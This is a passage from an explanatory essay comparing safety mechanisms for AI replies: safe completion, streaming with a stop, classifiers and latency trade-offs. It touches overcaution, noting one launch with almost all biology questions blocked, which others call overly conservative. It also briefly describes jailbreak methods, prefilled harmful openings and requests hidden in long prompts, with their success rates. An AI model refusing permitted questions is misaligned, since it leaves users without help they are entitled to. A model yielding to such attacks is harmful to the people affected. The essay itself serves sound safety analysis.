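| Safe completion | None | Details the model wrongly considers safe | A complete but limited answer | Missing detail that the user may not notice |

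Handing a stopped reply to another model would improve the first two rows, since the user would usually get a complete answer, though perhaps a less reliable one.

### What the advocates disagree about

Part of the disagreement is about how bad the harm could be. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, whereas Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI call refusing every virology question overly conservative and prefer a general answer. But a general answer is acceptable only if its details couldn't help much in causing harm, and experts may disagree about which details those are. The two companies differ less in practice than this suggests, because OpenAI also runs separate checks on biology and cybersecurity that can delay or block a reply.

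A deeper disagreement is about how far to trust the generator. Advice, self-correction and safe completion all require it to work as intended, even when a user is trying to manipulate it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on the Llama model that could restart, an attack that forced the reply to begin with harmful text succeeded 2.6% of the time, while one that disguised the request in a long prompt succeeded 37% of the time. A separate classifier can catch some of these failures. If the generator gives harmful replies to 10% of sensitive requests, and the classifier independently misses 10% of those replies, harmful replies get through for 1% of sensitive requests. The real figure would probably be higher, because an unusual or ambiguous request can cause both to fail.

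People who distrust the generator may still disagree about how much delay is acceptable. A user in a spoken conversation would find a six-second silence intolerable, which favours streaming with a stop or a very short buffer. When a program summarises documents overnight, nobody is waiting, so the delay from checking each complete reply hardly matters. Within a single task, an administrator might like to watch the explanation appear immediately but gladly wait a few seconds for a check on the whole script before the script can lock anyone's account.
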